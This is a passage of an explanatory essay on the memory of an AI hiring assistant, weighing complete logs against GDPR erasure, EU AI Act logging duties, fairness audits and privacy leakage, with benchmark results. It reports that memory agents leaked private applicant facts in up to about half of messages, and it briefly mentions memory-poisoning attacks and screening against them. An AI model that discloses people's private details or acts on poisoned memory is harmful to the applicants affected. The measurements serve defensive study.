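Recommender systems also have this problem. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists trade-offs between dimensions of trustworthiness among the field's open problems.

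### Complete logs and the right to erasure

The harness sends the model the whole context at every step, so a simple log complete enough to replay a session repeats the same sentence many times. Suppose the assistant saves the note about an applicant's dialysis on the first Monday and reads its memory file at the start of every weekday session. If each of the 29 later sessions over six weeks has 40 steps, the log will contain about 1,160 copies of the note. Deleting the line from the memory file removes none of them.

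If the company is in the EU, its legal obligations conflict. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, keep it no longer than necessary and, with some exceptions, erase it on request. KC and colleagues explain that it also restricts the use of data for purposes incompatible with the one it was collected for.

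The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, instead requires records of systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring. *Article 12*, on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 26*, on the same website, requires companies that use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Article 19*, in a copy of the Act hosted by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, sets the same minimum for developers.

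| Duty | Source | When it applies to hiring systems |
|---|---|---|
| Log events automatically | AI Act, Article 12 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Keep logs for at least six months | AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Achieve appropriate accuracy and resilience to errors | AI Act, Article 15 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Limit feedback loops in systems that continue to learn | AI Act, Article 15 | From 2 December 2027 |
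| Keep personal data no longer than necessary | GDPR, Article 5 | Now |
| Erase personal data on request, with exceptions | GDPR, Article 17 | Now |

The AI Act duties in this table were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until December 2027 for uses such as employment and credit assessment, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, the company has to follow the GDPR's limits on keeping data but not yet the AI Act's logging rules.

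A private company's high-risk system that is in use before the deadline stays exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A growing memory file probably doesn't count as a design change, so an exempt agent could come to behave quite differently without losing its exemption.

Once both laws apply, each allows for the other in some cases. The AI Act's six-month minimum doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise. The GDPR lets a company refuse erasure if another law obliges it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for a legal claim. Until December 2027, the company can't use the AI Act's logging duty as grounds for refusing. It could argue that it needs some records to defend itself against a discrimination claim, but this wouldn't justify keeping every applicant's file indefinitely.

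The GDPR may change too. In October 2026, the Council of the EU announced member states' position for negotiations on amending it (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data, according to White (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026). A European Trade Union Institute study found that the original proposal would weaken workers' data rights, according to an article by Muna Turki listed under *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

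The best remedy is to separate the log from the memory, so that the assistant reads only the memory and authorised investigators read the log. The log can also refer to a single encrypted copy of an applicant's text instead of repeating the text at every step. Destroying the key to that copy makes the text unreadable throughout the log but preserves the order of events, the tool calls and the software versions. Any summaries the assistant wrote from the text need to be encrypted and made unreadable in the same way.

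Current memory systems are far from this standard. *HEAMS*, a benchmark of memory systems (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, November 2026), tests whether agents can forget 100 facts when asked. A deletion counted only if the agent had known the fact beforehand and no longer revealed it. The best system, the researchers' own prototype MilaMem, erased 47. Letta erased 19, and the other three systems erased none. Some failures reflect the test setup, which did not give the agent access to Mem0's delete function. But even MilaMem's successful deletions only hide a record from search, and the text stays in a raw log.

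Demands for better explanations could make this harder. The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For the hiring assistant, a fuller log would include the manager's remarks and instructions, and therefore more personal data.

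### Trimming the history

Trimming an agent's history can stop old mistakes from leading to new ones, as in the running-total experiment, but it can also remove facts the agent needs and evidence of what went wrong.

Suppose the assistant misreads an applicant's qualifications in the second week and records the mistake in a note, and the harness deletes everything more than two weeks old. By the fifth week, the note is gone and can't mislead the assistant. However, the harness has also deleted a first-week message in which the manager promised someone else an interview, and the company can't find out whether the misreading affected other decisions.

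The simplest memory system that Goel and colleagues tested gives the model the most recent records up to a fixed limit. On LoCoMo, a test with fairly short histories, it answered 93.8% of questions correctly, more than any other system. On BEAM, which has longer histories, it scored 50.8% at 100,000 tokens but only about 30% at 500,000 and at 1 million. At those two lengths, the model received about 120,000 tokens per question, at most a quarter of the history. The other four systems, which select or condense records, scored 44–60%.

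An outdated record can also be useful. On STALE, which tests whether an agent notices that new information has replaced an old fact, the system that kept recent records word for word scored 69.8%, compared with 56.5% for the next best. Having both versions in order probably helped the model.

The harness can trim what the model reads while keeping the original in a restricted log. If a mistake is likely to matter again, leaving the model a short correction is better than removing the mistake without comment. In the planning-grid experiment, a truthful note about an earlier error improved later work. Similarly, MilaMem marks an old record as superseded and can return the newer one when a search finds the old one.

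Agents can't yet update facts reliably. When Goel and colleagues asked agents to change 164 facts, no system succeeded more than 6 times, and MilaMem succeeded 5 times. The test was demanding because the agent also had to update its answers about other facts that depended on the changed one, without mentioning the old version.

### Auditing fairness without protected attributes

To compare pass rates between ethnic groups, the company has to know applicants' ethnicity. The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of personal data, and the National Law Review lists ethnic origin, political opinions and health as examples. Sex and age aren't special categories, so the company can use them under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

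A tester could avoid collecting anyone's ethnicity by changing the name on an application and running it again, but this can miss indirect discrimination. Suppose 80% of majority applicants and 40% of minority applicants live near the office, and the note about local candidates leads the assistant to pass half of the nearby applicants and a tenth of the others. It then passes 42% of majority applicants and 26% of minority applicants, a ratio of 0.62. Changing the names would not reveal this gap, because the addresses would stay the same.

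The 2026 amendment to the AI Act makes such audits easier. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use special-category data to find and correct bias. Article 4a extends this permission to companies that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. Article 4a already applies, unlike the logging duties.

To use the data, the company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, and record why it needed them. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

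Article 4a mentions cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which describes an agent's memory well. The separate duty to limit feedback loops is narrower and, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 15, covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* illustrates this duty with a hiring assistant, but it is unclear whether the duty covers an agent whose memory grows while its weights stay fixed. The wording fits retraining best, but a biased note stored in memory can affect later decisions in just the way the duty is meant to prevent, so there is a good case for including memory.

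The company can reduce the conflict with privacy by asking for ethnicity on a separate, voluntary form and storing the answers under code numbers where the assistant can't read them. An auditor matches the answers to the decisions and reports only group totals. If there is a gap between groups, the company can look for its cause and delete the responsible note or tag it as biased.

Totals for small groups can still reveal information about individuals. Differential privacy would limit this, but at ε = 0.1 it would typically add an error of about 14 people, which is too large for an audit in which 21 of 75 applicants in a group passed. At ε = 1 the typical error is only about 1.4, but each applicant gets weaker protection. An employer with 100,000 applicants could use ε = 0.1 and still detect a gap.

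The deletion rule also suits a fixed model better than an agent. A manager's remark next week could bring back a bias the company has just corrected, and the auditor would then have to collect the data again.

### Leakage and usefulness

An agent that receives fewer personal facts can leak fewer, but it may also lack facts it needs. If the harness withholds the whole email about dialysis, the interview panel won't learn why the applicant made her request, but it also won't learn that she is available only in the afternoons.

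Goel and colleagues measured this trade-off on 729 tasks in which an agent wrote a message using stored personal information. Under the norms of contextual integrity, some facts were appropriate for the message and others were not. Every agent used GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning switched off. For the last row of the table, another language model checked each record MilaMem retrieved and withheld sensitive information unless the task clearly required it.

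| Memory | Private facts leaked | Permitted facts included | Helpful answers | Helpful answers with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 26.5% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Full context | 50.8% | 96.5% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 53.3% | 96.1% | 94.8% | 26.8% |
| Mem0 | 50.2% | 84.6% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Letta | 45.5% | 78.3% | 76.3% | 23.2% |
| MilaMem | 35.3% | 63.1% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with check | 16.7% | 57.5% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

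With the check, the agent included fewer permitted facts but gave more answers that were both helpful and free of leaks. This is possible because an answer can omit several permitted facts and still be helpful, whereas a single private fact counts as a leak. The share of answers that meet both conditions is

Pr(helpful and no leak) = Pr(helpful) × Pr(no leak, given helpful).

Without the check, the product is 74.9% × 41.2% = 30.9%. With it, the first factor falls to 70.1% but the second rises to 65.5%, so the product rises to 46.0%.

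An unhelpful answer scores the same on this combined measure as a helpful one that leaks. That is why an agent with no memory, two-thirds of whose answers were unhelpful, scored higher than every system without the check. Someone who values help more than secrecy would rank the systems differently.

Some designs also lose usefulness with little gain in privacy. Mem0 leaked almost as many private facts as full context did, but included 12 percentage points fewer of the permitted ones. A better design could avoid that loss. The check on MilaMem had a better trade-off, preventing about three leaks for every permitted fact lost (about 357 to 119).

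The improvement from the check is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but Goel and colleagues tested the check with only one memory system. They also used language models to judge the answers and did not compare those judgements with people's.

The filter in this test either showed or withheld each record as a whole, and a more precise one might do better still. Goel and colleagues suggest that a later version could remove only the sensitive part, so the panel would see "afternoons only" without the reason.

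Restricting memory can also make an agent more robust. When Goel and colleagues screened MilaMem's records for malicious content both when writing and when retrieving them, the share of poisoning attacks it resisted rose from 40.0% to 88.6%. Some agents may not need memory at all. On a mix of mathematics, science questions and tool calls, the best memory system beat an agent without memory by only 1.3 percentage points.

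### Design problems and choices of value

Better design can remove a conflict when different people need different records, or need them at different times. The company could divide the assistant's state into three stores:

| Store | Who can read it | When the company deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | The assistant | When it fills the posts |
| Log | Investigators handling a complaint | After six months, unless a claim is open |
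| Protected attributes | The fairness auditor | When it has corrected any bias, or at a fixed date if earlier |

Separate stores don't help when two people have opposing claims on the same record. Suppose one applicant asks why she lost to another, and the successful applicant asks the company to erase his data. A full explanation requires his scores. The company could remove his name, but in a small field she might still recognise him. The company has to decide whether her interest in an explanation outweighs his interest in privacy.

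Sometimes sharing the permitted fact reveals the private one. If a candidate uses a wheelchair, the person booking the interview room has to know that she needs an accessible one. The assistant can leave out the diagnosis, but it can't request a suitable room without suggesting that somebody has a disability. The candidate may prefer to make the request herself, so the company should ask her first.

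The right balance between leaks and omissions also depends on how much harm each would do. In hiring, an unnecessary mention of an illness could lose someone a job, while a missing detail may require only another email. In an emergency room, leaving out a drug allergy could kill the patient, so a hospital might reasonably accept more unnecessary disclosure to its doctors.
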